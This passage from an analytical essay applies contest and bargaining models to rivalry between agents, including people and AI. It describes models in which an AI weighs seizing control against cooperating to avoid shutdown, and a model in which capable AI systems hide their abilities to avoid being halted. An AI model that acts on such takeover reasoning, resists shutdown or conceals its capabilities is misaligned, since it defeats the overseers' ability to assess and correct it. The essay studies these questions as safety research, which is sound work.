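The set-up is a reasonable model of a fast learner facing an opponent that can't respond in time, but a poor model of two firms, two states or two comparable AI systems, which would each adjust to what the other does. In those cases, one would mainly need to know the equilibrium, which the experiments leave out.

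Even with a fast learner and a slow one, the experiments measure only how useful each situation is to each agent, and a situation can be good for one agent and bad for the other without the two fighting. The correlation counts every joint state equally, including those the agents would rarely reach. It also doesn't measure whether the agents use resources to oppose each other or end up in a damaging conflict. A positive correlation wouldn't guarantee peace either. Two friends playing the building game *Minecraft* may benefit from each other's progress nearly all the time, but only one of them can mine a particular block of gold.

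Harris and Suo write that their conclusions are grounded in "anecdotal examples rather than in a systematic investigation", and that they had room to describe only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. They think misalignment by default is fairly robust, but say they could be wrong and that being wrong would be good news. They suggest, among other things, trying other kinds of reward. In their grids, every joint state matters somewhat to both agents, whereas real rewards are often sparse, with a few outcomes mattering enormously and most hardly at all.

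Publicity for the experiments made bolder claims. Jeremie Harris called the work "the first experimental demonstration of power-seeking in AI" in *New Research*, a summary of his podcast interview with Edouard Harris, and wrote that preventing competition between people and advanced AI might require extreme precision in design. The two men had co-founded the company behind the experiments. But the agents were ideal planners, not trained AI systems of the kind people use. Their policies came from value iteration, a standard method for calculating optimal behaviour in a small, fully known world. The claim about extreme precision also fits poorly with the results, since a reward correlation of only 0.2 was enough to remove the negative correlation on the 3×3 grid.

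### Later work

The company, Gladstone AI, released its code in October 2022 as a toolkit called POWERplay. The toolkit estimates POWER for one or two agents and includes saved results and functions for reproducing every figure from the original posts. Gladstone AI hoped that a graduate student who knew some Python could start reproducing the experiments within an hour and have new results within a week. No outside group seems to have published a replication, so the evidence for the correlations still comes only from the original work.

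Later studies that used empowerment instead of POWER bear on two of the doubts about the grid worlds. Yang and colleagues gave their user and bystander separate target squares, so neither was rewarded according to where the other stood, but blocking still occurred. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them stopped on the bystander's target and stayed there for the rest of the run. In another, the assistant arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it.

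Assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps produced both the lowest and the highest rates of harm that Yang and colleagues found, 27% and 96% of layouts. Assistants that inferred the user's goal and worked towards it did harm most often, and those that maximised the user's empowerment did so least often. The empowerment-maximising assistants probably had less to gain from freezing the bystander because they already planned for one who moved at random. When Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the empowerment of both people, it helped the bystander in about half of the layouts where the user-only assistant had done harm. It made no significant difference in the rest, and the user earned less reward.

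Like H, their bystander could not adapt. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) treats its agents symmetrically. Each agent tries to increase its own empowerment, and the calculation looks for a Nash equilibrium in which each agent's influence over its own future is as large as possible given the disturbance the others cause. When picking its actual moves, however, each agent assumes that the others do nothing, so the agents don't fully anticipate one another. These agents seek power for its own sake, whereas H and A seek it as a means to some other goal.

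In the simplest case, two agents each turn a pendulum, and an elastic tendon joins the tips. Each agent seeks influence over its pendulum's angle, called empowerment, and has a lot of it when the pendulum is upright. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing its pendulum upright and hold it there, while the tendon restrained the weaker agent's pendulum. When their strengths were similar, both pendulums could end up upright, though each agent generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent would have had.

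Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 125 agents that normally turn to match their neighbours' direction. As the flock lined up, each agent lost control over its own heading. When every agent instead tried to keep its own empowerment high, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed well above the ordinary flock's.

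## How much agents spend fighting over one position

Economists use contest models to study what an agent would give up to get into a good situation or to keep a rival out, which the grid-world experiments did not measure. In a contest, each agent chooses how much effort to put into winning a prize that only one of them can have. Effort might mean soldiers, legal fees, lobbying or computing power, and an agent doesn't get it back even if it wins.

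A contest success function turns the agents' efforts into their chances of winning. In the standard one, if agent 1 spends x₁ and agent 2 spends x₂, agent 1 wins with probability:

p₁ = x₁ᵐ / (x₁ᵐ + x₂ᵐ)

The exponent m, the decisiveness of the contest, sets how strongly a lead in effort raises the chance of winning. When m is 1, an agent's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. An agent that puts in twice as much effort as its rival wins 59% of the time if m is 0.5, 67% if m is 1 and 80% if m is 2.

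The economist Gordon Tullock used this formula in 1980 to study people competing for government favours, and it later became widely used in research on conflict. In *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) reviewed that research and knew of no attempt to estimate such a formula from real conflicts. We can therefore use the formula to work out whether a condition raises or lowers spending, but not how much agents would spend in a real conflict.

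### Two agents and a prize of 100

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each of two agents and m is 1. Agent 1's expected payoff is:

100 × x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) − x₁

Agent 1 should keep adding effort until one more unit raises its expected winnings by exactly 1, which is what the unit costs. Taking the derivative gives this condition:

100 × x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)² = 1

Agent 2's condition is the same, except that x₁ replaces x₂ on top of the fraction. Both conditions can hold only if the two efforts are equal. If each effort is x, the condition becomes 100x / 4x² = 1, so x is 25.

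Each agent then wins half the time and expects a net gain of 50 − 25 = 25. Together they spend 50, half the value of the prize. If they had spent nothing and tossed a coin for it, each would have expected 50.

But both agents spending nothing is not an equilibrium. If agent 2 spends nothing, agent 1 can spend 1, win for certain and end up with 99 instead of 50. Agent 2's best reply to 1 is 9, agent 1's best reply to 9 is 21, and agent 2's best reply to 21 is about 24.8. Spending climbs towards 25 each, where neither agent gains by changing its own amount. If the agents could choose only between 0 and 25, this would be a prisoner's dilemma like the one at the guarded junction.

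Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, argue that arming is a convergent drive for AI systems that may have to fight rivals. The contest model gives this some support, because agents with different goals have the same reason to arm if the prize would serve those goals. But they have this reason only if there is a rival and even a tiny force can take everything from an undefended holder.

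The agents don't have to fight a battle to waste these resources. As Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out, p₁ can also stand for agent 1's share of a prize that the two sides divide according to their strength. Each side may keep an army only to deter the other and to bargain from a better position, and the 25 it spent on the army is gone all the same. These models measure waste on arming, which can occur without any open fighting. (Whether armed agents would rather settle than fight is a separate question.)

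With n agents and m equal to 1, each agent's chance of winning the position is its share of the total effort. The same method gives an equilibrium in which each agent spends 100(n − 1)/n².

| Agents | Each spends | Total spent | Each expects to net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

As the number of rivals grows, each agent spends less because it is less likely to win, but their combined spending rises towards the full value of the position. Positions that are useful for many goals attract the most rivals, so if only one agent can hold one of them, the contest may use up almost all of the position's value.

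### Stakes and decisiveness

With two agents, each spends m × V/4 on effort in equilibrium, where V is the value of the prize. Doubling the prize doubles both their spending and their expected net gain, so the fraction of the prize they waste stays the same.

Agents with different goals will often value a position differently. This reduces the waste, because the agent that values it less has little reason to try hard, so the other doesn't need to either. Suppose m is 1 and the prize is worth 100 to the first agent but only 25 to the second. In equilibrium, the first spends 16 and the second spends 4. The first wins 80% of the time and gains 64 on average after subtracting what it spent, while the second gains 1. They spend 20 in total, compared with 50 when the prize was worth 100 to both.

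Agents spend more when the contest is more decisive (a higher m). If both value the prize at 100, each spends 12.5 when m is 0.5, 25 when m is 1 and 50 when m is 2. When m is 2, they expect to net nothing, because their combined spending equals the value of the prize. When m is above 2, no pair of fixed efforts is an equilibrium, because each agent would be spending more than it could expect to win.

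In one derivation of the formula that Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe, a higher m means that luck has less influence on who wins. Rivals therefore spend more when the side that tries harder reliably wins than when the contest is close to a lottery. This is a drawback for anyone who wants contests to pick the most capable agent, because rivals spend more on a more accurate contest.

### Unequal strength and the defender's advantage

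So far, equal efforts have meant equal chances. To give one side an advantage, we can weight the efforts. With m equal to 1:

p₁ = w·x₁ / (w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂)

When both sides spend the same, agent 1 wins with probability w. At w = 0.8, each unit of agent 1's effort counts as much as four units of its rival's, perhaps because agent 1 is stronger or is defending a fortified position.

In equilibrium the two agents still spend equal amounts, but the amount is now 100 × w × (1 − w). At w = 0.8 each spends 16, and they net 64 and 4. At w = 0.9 each spends 9, and they net 81 and 1. The more lopsided the contest, the less either side gains from extra effort. The formula is symmetrical, so an advantage for the attacker reduces spending as much as an equal advantage for the defender, although it changes who gets the prize.

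A defender's advantage can therefore increase waste when the attacker is stronger. Suppose each unit of the attacker's effort counts for four of the defender's, and each agent spends 16. If walls make the defender's effort four times as effective, the contest becomes even and each agent spends 25. The defender's expected net gain rises from 4 to 25, even though the two agents together waste more of the prize. Each agent would spend less than 16 only if the walls made the defender's effort more than 16 times as effective.

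Defending is also harder when there are several positions to defend. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) surveys models known as Colonel Blotto games, in which each side divides a fixed budget among several positions and wins those where it spends more than its rival. In the version the paper uses most, each side's spending must stay within its budget only on average. An agent can then expect to win half the total value if its budget equals its rival's, and 75% if its budget is twice as large.

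Suppose a defender has to hold all five positions and an attacker needs to take only one. With equal budgets, the defender succeeds 10% of the time, because it has to spread its resources over all five positions while the attacker picks one at random and sends everything there. The defender needs five times the attacker's budget to succeed half the time.

Resources that the defender commits in advance also protect less than resources it can still move. When the defender has twice the attacker's budget, a mobile force secures 75% of the total value, but fixed defences of the same size secure only 50% because the attacker can see where they are.

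### Alliances

Suppose six agents want the prize of 100 and m is 1. If each fights for itself, they spend 83 in total. If they form two teams of three, each agreeing in advance to split the prize equally, the total falls to 17. Each member spends its own resources but gets only a third of what its effort wins, so it spends less. Relying on teammates to do the work usually hurts a team, but here it saves resources because the extra effort would only have cancelled out the other team's.

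The agreement to share might not hold. If the members of the winning team then fight each other for the prize, the six agents spend 72 in total, mostly in this second contest. That is still less than 83. But if all six form a single team and can't agree on how to share, they are back in the original contest and spend 83 again.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas reach similar conclusions from a more general model. Stable groups tend to make conflict less severe, even when their members fight over the spoils. If groups could commit to a sharing rule, the best arrangement would be a single group of everyone. But when settling disputes inside the group uses up resources, smaller rival groups are generally more efficient.

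An alliance can also help its members at the expense of a common opponent. In a model that Paarporn and Marden describe, two agents each defend their own positions against the same opponent, and neither cares what happens to the other. Suppose the agents have budgets of 10 and 90, the opponent has 40, and each agent's positions are worth 100. The opponent does best to send 30 against the weaker agent and 10 against the stronger. The weaker agent can then expect to keep about 17, and the stronger about 94.

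If the stronger agent gives 10 of its budget to the weaker one, the opponent does best to send all 40 against the weaker agent. Both agents gain from the gift, since the weaker one now expects to keep 25 and the stronger one keeps all 100. Before the gift, the opponent had so little left to win from the weaker agent that it did better to send some of its forces against the stronger one.

When two agents face a common opponent, one can sometimes reduce the conflict it faces, without any agreement, by giving the opponent part of the disputed territory. What remains is less attractive, so the opponent turns to the other agent. Publicly throwing away part of its own budget never helps the agent.

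### When spending nothing is stable

The result that somebody always arms comes from a feature of the standard formula. An agent that spends nothing loses everything to a rival that spends anything at all. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, thought this unrealistic, since countries do sometimes surrender or leave each other in peace. He compared it with a formula that uses the difference between the efforts instead of their ratio:

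p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x₂ − x₁)))

Here k plays a similar role to m. An agent that spends nothing still has some chance of winning the prize, or keeps some share of it. When neither spends anything, a small effort brings an agent only a small gain, which may be less than it spent. Both agents spending nothing is an equilibrium if the prize is worth no more than 4/k to either of them. If k is 0.04, for example, both can spend nothing on a prize worth 100 and expect 50 each.

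One agent may also submit to the other. In Hirshleifer's example, k is again 0.04, and the prize is worth 400 to one agent and 100 to the other. The agent that values the prize more spends about 66 and gets 93% of it. The other spends nothing and gets the remaining 7%, because anything it spent would exceed the value of the extra share it gained.

This formula does not guarantee peace either. If two agents value the prize about equally and at more than 4/k, no pair of fixed efforts is stable, so they have to randomise their efforts.

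Hirshleifer suggests that the ratio formula suits an open battlefield where both sides are fully informed and their weapons never lose effectiveness. He suggests the difference formula for places with refuges, where information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. The winner there would need a lot of effort to hunt down the last of the spoils, even if nobody resisted. Whether two agents can safely leave a position undefended may therefore depend on how much a small force could take from them. For example, a small force could probably take much less from land with many hiding places than from a bank account that anyone with the password can empty.

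### Can armed rivals coexist for long?

In this literature, anarchy is a situation in which agents can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, argued that anarchy can settle into an order in which each agent divides its effort between using what it has and fighting to keep or extend it. This order is fragile, and can dissolve into a formless state he called "amorphy" or give way to an organised system such as a hierarchy.

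He found that anarchy lasts only under two conditions. Decisiveness must be low, so that returns to fighting effort diminish strongly and a small lead doesn't grow into a complete victory. Each agent's income must also stay above the minimum it needs to survive. The simple contest shows how the income condition might fail. If each agent needs to net 10, two agents fighting over a prize of 100 can both survive, because they net 25 each. Five agents net only 4 each, so at least some of them will disappear.

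Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, challenged this result. Hirshleifer had treated each side as a single actor, and in his model the balance between fighting and production breaks down abruptly once decisiveness is too high. Hausken instead modelled groups whose members each decide how much to contribute. He found that a mixture of fighting and production is then stable even when decisiveness is high and each member needs a large income. Higher decisiveness makes the balance easier to upset, but gradually rather than suddenly. The two teams of three show why groups may be less dangerous to each other than individuals are, since their members hold back. If so, a closely coordinated group, such as many copies of one program with the same goal, should behave more like Hirshleifer's single actor and be more dangerous to its rivals.

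*Creating a Cooperative Future* (Omohundro, 2009) gives another reason why unequal agents might coexist. It considers agents that can redesign their own physical structure. An agent on its own would tend to be compact and save energy, but an agent with enemies would make itself so complicated that its enemies would have to waste resources observing and modelling it. This "Mutually Assured Distraction" uses up resources on all sides, which gives every agent a reason to look for a peaceful alternative.

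The weaker agent can keep up because setting a hard problem takes much less work than solving it. With encryption, for example, a cheap laptop can scramble a file in seconds, and an attacker with far more computing power may never read it without the key. Omohundro concludes that some range of weaker agents can coexist with stronger ones.

He assumes that P ≠ NP, an unproved conjecture which implies that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that hard problems exist, whereas a defender has to be able to produce them on demand. The argument is also weaker for possessions that an attacker can use without understanding them. Encryption can protect data or designs, but it does much less for an agent standing at a junction, because an attacker can push it aside.

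### Producing or seizing

In the contests above, the prize exists whatever the agents do. But agents often fight over things they have also produced, and they can't spend the same resources on both arms and production. Economists call this the choice between guns and butter.

Suppose two agents each have an endowment R. Each puts some amount g into arms and turns the rest into goods. They then fight over all the goods, or divide them by strength. With m equal to 1, agent 1 expects:

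g₁ / (g₁ + g₂) × (2R − g₁ − g₂)

If agent 1 arms more, it gets a larger share of a smaller total. In equilibrium these two effects balance, which gives g₂(2R − g₁ − g₂) = g₁(g₁ + g₂). When both agents arm equally, this becomes 2R − 2g = 2g, so g is R/2. Each agent puts half its endowment into arms and ends up with R/2, but would have had R if neither had armed. The fraction that goes into arms is m/(m + 1), so greater decisiveness m makes this worse, as in the simple contest.

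Wealth gives little protection. If one agent starts with 140 and the other with 60, both still put 50 into arms, and each ends up with half of the remaining 100. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer agent puts most of its endowment into arms because it has less to lose by giving up production and more to gain by seizing the other's output. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that this exact equality depends on simplifying assumptions. If the agents dislike risk, or if their resources are more productive when combined, the richer one is more likely to win.

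Being good at production can even be a disadvantage. Suppose two agents each start with 100 units of resources, but one turns each unit into 4 units of goods and the other into only 1. The productive agent gives up four units of goods for each unit of arms, while its rival gives up one, so the productive agent arms less. In equilibrium it arms with 42 and its rival with 83. Total output is about 250, and the productive agent gets only a third of it, about 83. The unproductive agent gets about 167, more than the 100 it could have made alone if nobody could steal.

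Both agents would still have been better off with some division of the 500 that they could have produced without arms. But the unproductive agent would lose if property simply became secure and everyone kept what they made, so it has reason to resist that change. Garfinkel and Skaperdas see this pattern in much of human history, when kings and knights owed their standard of living to their command of violence rather than to anything they produced.

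Fighters don't always drive out producers, though. In *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 players on a grid. Cooperators created wealth together, defectors exploited them, and fighters staked part of their resources in contests with their neighbours. Players tended to copy neighbours who had done better. When the stakes were high enough, fighters and cooperators survived side by side, even when the temptation to defect was strong enough for defectors to take over a population without fighters. But the winner of each contest took the loser's stake, so fighting transferred wealth without destroying it, whereas in the guns-and-butter model, resources that go into arms are lost to everyone.

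### Assuming the worst about a rival

Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, found that frightened agents arm less heavily in the guns-and-butter model. They compared equilibrium players with players who use the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst possible result is least bad. The rule is sensible in a constant-sum game, and they wanted to know what happens to people who use it everywhere.

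The worst case here is a rival that puts its entire endowment into arms. That rival produces nothing, so the two fight over only the agent's own goods, and every unit the agent adds to its arms reduces them. The agent's best choice is to arm with about 0.41R, which guarantees it about 0.17R. If both agents plan for this worst case, each arms with about 0.41R. They produce more goods and still split them equally, so each ends up with about 0.59R instead of 0.5R.

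Hargreaves Heap and Seven examined every symmetric game in which two players have three options each and no two outcomes are equally good for a player. In the games with exactly one equilibrium in fixed choices, two maximin players reached that equilibrium 73% of the time. Both did better than the equilibrium in 4% of the games and worse in 23%. Neither way of playing was better in every game, and the researchers don't conclude that pessimism is generally good for people. At the guarded junction, for instance, the worst payoff is 2 for leaving it open and 4 for guarding it, so two maximin players both guard and do no better than anyone else.

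Minimax is the rule of choosing whatever most limits the opponent's best result. It coincides with maximin in constant-sum games but can differ from it in other games. Two maximin players can sometimes both do better than they would at an equilibrium, which two minimax players never can. Protecting oneself against a hostile rival is therefore less harmful, at least in this respect, than trying to limit what the rival gets.

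The lower level of arms is not stable if either agent stops assuming the worst. With R at 100, two maximin players each end up with 58.6. If one of them notices that the other has only 41 in arms, it can raise its own arms to about 50 and end up with 59.4. This increases its own payoff by less than 1 and reduces the other agent's by 9.

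## When a bargain beats a fight, and how hidden strength can wreck it

Two agents that have armed can still avoid the further losses of a fight, even though they can't get back what they spent. A fight destroys things the two sides could have shared, and both usually know this beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that to explain a war we therefore have to show why the two sides didn't reach a deal that both would have preferred, not just that each hoped to gain from fighting.

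### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, and each loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. A expects 60 − 10 = 50 from a fight, so it will accept any share above 50. B expects 40 − 10 = 30, so it will let A have anything up to 70. Both therefore do better than fighting with any division in the bargaining range, where A gets between 50 and 70.

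If the prize is worth V and A wins with probability p, the range of shares for A runs from:

pV − (A's cost of fighting) to pV + (B's cost of fighting)

Its width is the sum of the two costs, because the agents can share whatever a fight would have destroyed.

Both agents in the example would rather fight than give up the prize for nothing. But A would rather have a guaranteed 60 than fight, and B would rather have a guaranteed 40.

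The range depends on what each side could get by force, not on what it had before. If B held the whole prize until A turned up, B can now expect to keep only 30 to 50. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) applies this point to people and AI. A peaceful deal that wastes nothing and suits both sides can still leave the weaker side worse off than if the two had never met.

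### What makes the range wider or narrower

If fighting costs each side only 2 instead of 10, the range shrinks to 58–62. If B's cost rises to 25 while A's stays at 10, the range runs from 50 to 85. Both sides then prefer more deals to a fight, but the added deals all favour A, because B would lose more by fighting.

A more valuable prize makes the range of possible deals smaller relative to the prize. If the prize is worth 1,000 and each side still loses 10 by fighting, the range runs from 590 to 610, which is 2% of the prize instead of 20%. Positions that are useful for many goals may be very valuable. Unless fights over them are also very destructive, even small errors about who would win could prevent a deal.

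Risk aversion can create a range of bargains that both agents prefer to fighting, even when fighting wastes nothing. A risk-averse agent prefers a sure 50 to an even chance of 100 or nothing, while a risk-neutral agent values the two equally. Suppose each agent's satisfaction is the square root of what it gets, so the whole prize of 100 gives a satisfaction of 10. A has a 60% chance of winning a fight, so its expected satisfaction is 6, the same as from a certain 36. B has a 40% chance, so its expected satisfaction is 4, the same as from a certain 16. Both therefore prefer any split that gives A between 36 and 84 to a fight.

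*Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006) shows that diminishing returns in production have the same effect. If the prize is land, for example, the winner of a fight ends up with more than it can farm well and the loser with too little, so both expect to produce more by dividing it.

Agents that like risk are harder to satisfy. If satisfaction is the square of what an agent gets, A wants more than 77 for certain and B wants more than 63. These add up to more than 100, so under any split at least one of them would rather fight, at least if fighting wastes nothing. Fearon compares a leader with such preferences to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many such leaders have existed.

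Some goals need only a modest share of the prize. Suppose A can use at most 30 units, and its satisfaction rises in proportion to its share up to that point. If A has a 60% chance of winning a fight, a certain 18 units is just as good as fighting. Even if A were sure to win, 30 units would be enough. By contrast, an agent that can always use more, and is sure to win a fight without losses, will accept nothing less than the whole prize.

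In Mohseni's model, an AI with unlimited wants that cares nothing for people would leave them resources only if it needed their work or they could hurt it. Suppose people need 10% of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI would lose 6% of its output without their help and another 3% in a fight, it won't give up 10% to avoid losing 9%. Mohseni assumes, but doesn't prove, that both losses shrink as AI becomes more capable.

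An AI that cares somewhat about people will give them more. But as the AI becomes more capable, the care it needs approaches perfect alignment if its wants are unlimited, and stays below that if a limited amount can satisfy them.

Spite narrows the range. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a series written with Martin and DiGiovanni, lists spite among the preferences that make agents more prone to conflict. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) A spiteful agent sees its rival's losses as partial compensation for its own. Suppose that A and B each subtract half of the other's payoff from their own. With the original costs of 10 each, the range shrinks from 50–70 to about 57–63. If each subtracts all of the other's payoff, the game becomes constant-sum, and the only division left gives A 60, which both consider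 no better or worse than fighting.

Clifton thinks an agent is unlikely to be so spiteful that it loses nothing from conflict. But training could encourage milder spite. If developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, an agent can improve its standing by hurting the others, even if it also hurts itself somewhat.

### Prizes that can't be divided

Some junctions, like a throne, have room for only one agent. If either A or B must get the whole prize, A's share is 100 or 0. Both are outside the range of 50 to 70 that both sides prefer to fighting, so one side always prefers to fight.

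Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could cause a war between rational states, but he doubts that this happens often. Whoever gets the prize can compensate the other side with money or a concession on another issue. Rivals can also take turns or draw lots. Fearon notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts and avoid wars between families. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. The candidates could in principle have alternated, but Fearon points out that this would have broken too many conventions to be workable. In his view, issues are often indivisible because of domestic politics rather than the nature of the issues themselves.

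If A and B draw lots and A wins with probability 0.6, A expects 60 and B expects 40. Each has the same odds as in a fight, without the losses that fighting causes. But Clifton points out that the loser has no reason to respect the draw. If B loses, it gets nothing, but it could still expect 30 from fighting. The lottery therefore works only if the agents can bind themselves to the result.

Compensation can be more stable. Suppose A takes the prize and pays B 35 over time. B has no reason to attack, because it would expect only 30 from a fight. A has a reason to keep paying, because a fight would leave it with 50 on average instead of 65.

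### An agent that is unsure of winning

Shulman (2010) argued in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that an AI's drive to gather resources is less dangerous when the AI might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. An attack is then less likely to succeed, which also gives the AI less reason to attempt one.

Suppose an AI values a successful attack at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 40. It gains 60 by attacking if it is certain to succeed, and 10 on average if its chance is 50%. If its chance is 30%, it would lose 10 on average, so it doesn't attack. The danger from this last AI is therefore zero, not 30% of the danger from an AI that is sure to win. Shulman suggested two ways to make cooperation more attractive. Developers could build systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy, and people could credibly promise potentially dangerous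 systems a better deal.

Shulman added in a later abstract, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, that agents with many different goals will tend to be risk-averse about resources, so they would accept a credible offer unless they were very likely to win. If this is right, the variety of goals behind instrumental convergence also makes settlement more likely. But the argument doesn't apply to an agent whose satisfaction rises in proportion to its resources, such as one that wants as many paperclips as possible.

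According to Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would cooperate only if offered more than half of it. Forethought therefore proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources, and thinks a wide range of risk attitudes would work. Its running example is an AI with a utility of 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. This AI gains very little from wealth beyond a few hundred dollars. If it has a 50% chance of taking over and a 51% chance of getting what people promise it, an offer of about $394 is enough for it to cooperate. If it trusted the promise completely, about $70 would be enough.

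In this example, a deal depends on whether the AI trusts people to pay. If it thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to pay, no offer will persuade it, and Forethought expects extremely powerful systems to be in that position. An AI may also refuse a deal because it is too risk-averse. If it cares almost only about its first few dollars, it would rather take a 99% chance of stealing $10 than accept a 51% chance of receiving $394.

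Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, comes to a much gloomier conclusion. In his model, an AI earns a reward of 1 at each step, and people shut it down with probability p at each step. The AI can instead pay a one-time cost C to seize control, after which nobody can shut it down. With a discount factor of γ, its two options are worth:

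Cooperate: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

Confront: γ / (1 − γ) − C

If γ is 0.99 and p is 1%, cooperation is worth 50.25 and confrontation is worth 99 − C. The AI confronts people unless C is at least 48.75, nearly 49 steps' worth of reward. A less patient AI, with γ at 0.9 and a 10% risk of shutdown per step, confronts them only if C is below about 3.7. When γ is 0.5 and the risk is 50%, the AI wouldn't confront them even if C were zero, because seizing control takes up a step in which it could have earned a reward.

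Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible if the AI loses nothing by confronting people. Either it will attack or people will expect an attack and shut it down first. He conjectures that one such AI among several could draw all of them into conflict.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions that a takeover always succeeds, that the risk of shutdown is fixed and that nobody can make an offer. If C is 1 and a failed takeover leaves the AI with nothing further, then with γ at 0.99 and p at 1%, the AI needs at least a 52% chance of success, which is Shulman's point. If takeovers always succeed but people can credibly reduce the risk of shutdown to 0.1% per step, the AI confronts them only when C is below about 8, instead of 48.75. People might find this too much to concede, since they would lose most of their ability to stop the AI. But we can't tell whether the two sides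 would fight without comparing the deals open to them, and Saklakov's model doesn't include any.

### Gambling on a rival's weakness

In the examples so far, A and B have known what a fight would cost each side. Suppose now that B's cost of fighting is either 5 or 25, with equal odds, and that only B knows which. A still wins a fight with probability 0.6 and has a fighting cost of 10, win or lose. A can make a single demand, which B must either accept or fight.

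B will let A have up to 65 if B is tough, with a cost of 5, and up to 85 if B is vulnerable, with a cost of 25. If A demands 65, they always settle. If A demands 85, a vulnerable B accepts but a tough B fights, and a fight is worth 50 to A. The higher demand is worth (85 + 50)/2 = 67.5 to A on average, so A prefers it and fights half the time.

A gains only 2.5 on average from the gamble. A tough B gets 35 either way, but a vulnerable B gets 15 instead of 35, so B loses 10 on average. Together they lose 7.5 on average, because half the time they fight and lose 15 between them. Neither has miscalculated. There is always a deal that both would prefer to the fight, but A doesn't know which deal it is.

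If A believed that B was tough with a probability above 57%, it would demand 65 and settle rather than take this gamble. It would also settle if it knew more about B's costs. For example, if A knew they were either 12 or 18, it could get 72 for certain, while demanding 78 would get it only 64 on average.

Taylor (2024), in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, found a similar pattern in a model of a government and a rebel group. The government offers the rebels a share of the country's resources, and a random event then makes the rebels stronger or weaker before either side decides whether to fight. When the possible change in strength is small, the government offers enough to guarantee peace, and it offers more as the uncertainty grows. Beyond a certain level of uncertainty, it starts to offer less and risk a war, even in some cases where a large enough offer would still have guaranteed peace.

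In Taylor's model, both sides see how strong the rebels turn out to be, and war breaks out because they can't renegotiate once they know. Better monitoring would help in either model, but when neither side has hidden anything, as in Taylor's, a second round of talks might be enough.

Uncertainty about who would win can also remove the bargaining range. Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 100, and fighting would cost each of them 10. A thinks it would win with probability 0.8, while B puts A's chance at only 0.4. A then wants at least 70, and B will concede at most 50. With these costs, they can find a deal only if A's estimate of its own chances is no more than 20 percentage points above B's. If the prize is worth 1,000 and the costs stay the same, a gap of more than 2 points rules out a deal.

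Fearon points out that fully rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same estimate. If they disagree, each should suspect that the other knows something it doesn't, and they could avoid a damaging fight by sharing what they know. He therefore concludes that such disagreements, like A's mistaken demand, arise because at least one side has private information and something stops it from sharing it.

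In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that people and AI systems of roughly equal power would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win a war. They would have no earlier wars with each other to learn from, and test scores don't translate into chances of victory. These reasons show that the outcome would be hard to predict, but two sides that are equally unsure can treat the odds as even and settle. Goldstein's better argument is that the two sides might analyse the same evidence differently. People might also be so used to thinking of AI as a tool that they would never consider that they could lose.

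### Why B can't simply announce its strength

If B could credibly tell A what a fight would cost B, the two would never need to fight. But a vulnerable B gains 20 if A believes it is tough, so both kinds of B will claim to be tough. A learns nothing from the claim and makes the same demand as before.

Fearon's main example is the crisis that led to the First World War. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had written three days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, meanwhile, didn't want his country to look like the aggressor, so he concealed its support for Austria's plans and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. According to Fearon, this may be why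 the British foreign secretary didn't see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it had become harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

Actions such as mobilising troops or signing a treaty with an ally can be more convincing than words if they require a sacrifice. But wasting resources isn't enough in the example of A and B. A vulnerable B would give up as much as 20 to pass as tough, so a tough B would have to give up more than that to prove itself. Even if A then demanded only 65, the tough B would be left with less than 15, when it could have gotten 35 by fighting.

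A signal works better if sending it harms a tough agent less than a vulnerable one. Taking a real risk of war is such a signal, because a tough agent has less to fear from war. Fearon concludes that states may rationally run such risks to show their resolve, so signalling can sometimes make war more likely.

Agents may also want to look weaker than they are. Mohseni models people who would halt any AI they recognised as highly capable. In the model, every highly capable AI hides its ability if such systems are not too common and what an AI loses by hiding is less than the value of continuing multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. This includes AI systems that share people's goals, as long as they value continuing. Catching an AI hiding its ability therefore wouldn't show that its goals were bad. Mohseni recommends against using capability alone to decide whether to halt an AI, because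 doing so gives every capable system a reason to hide.

### When proof would solve the problem

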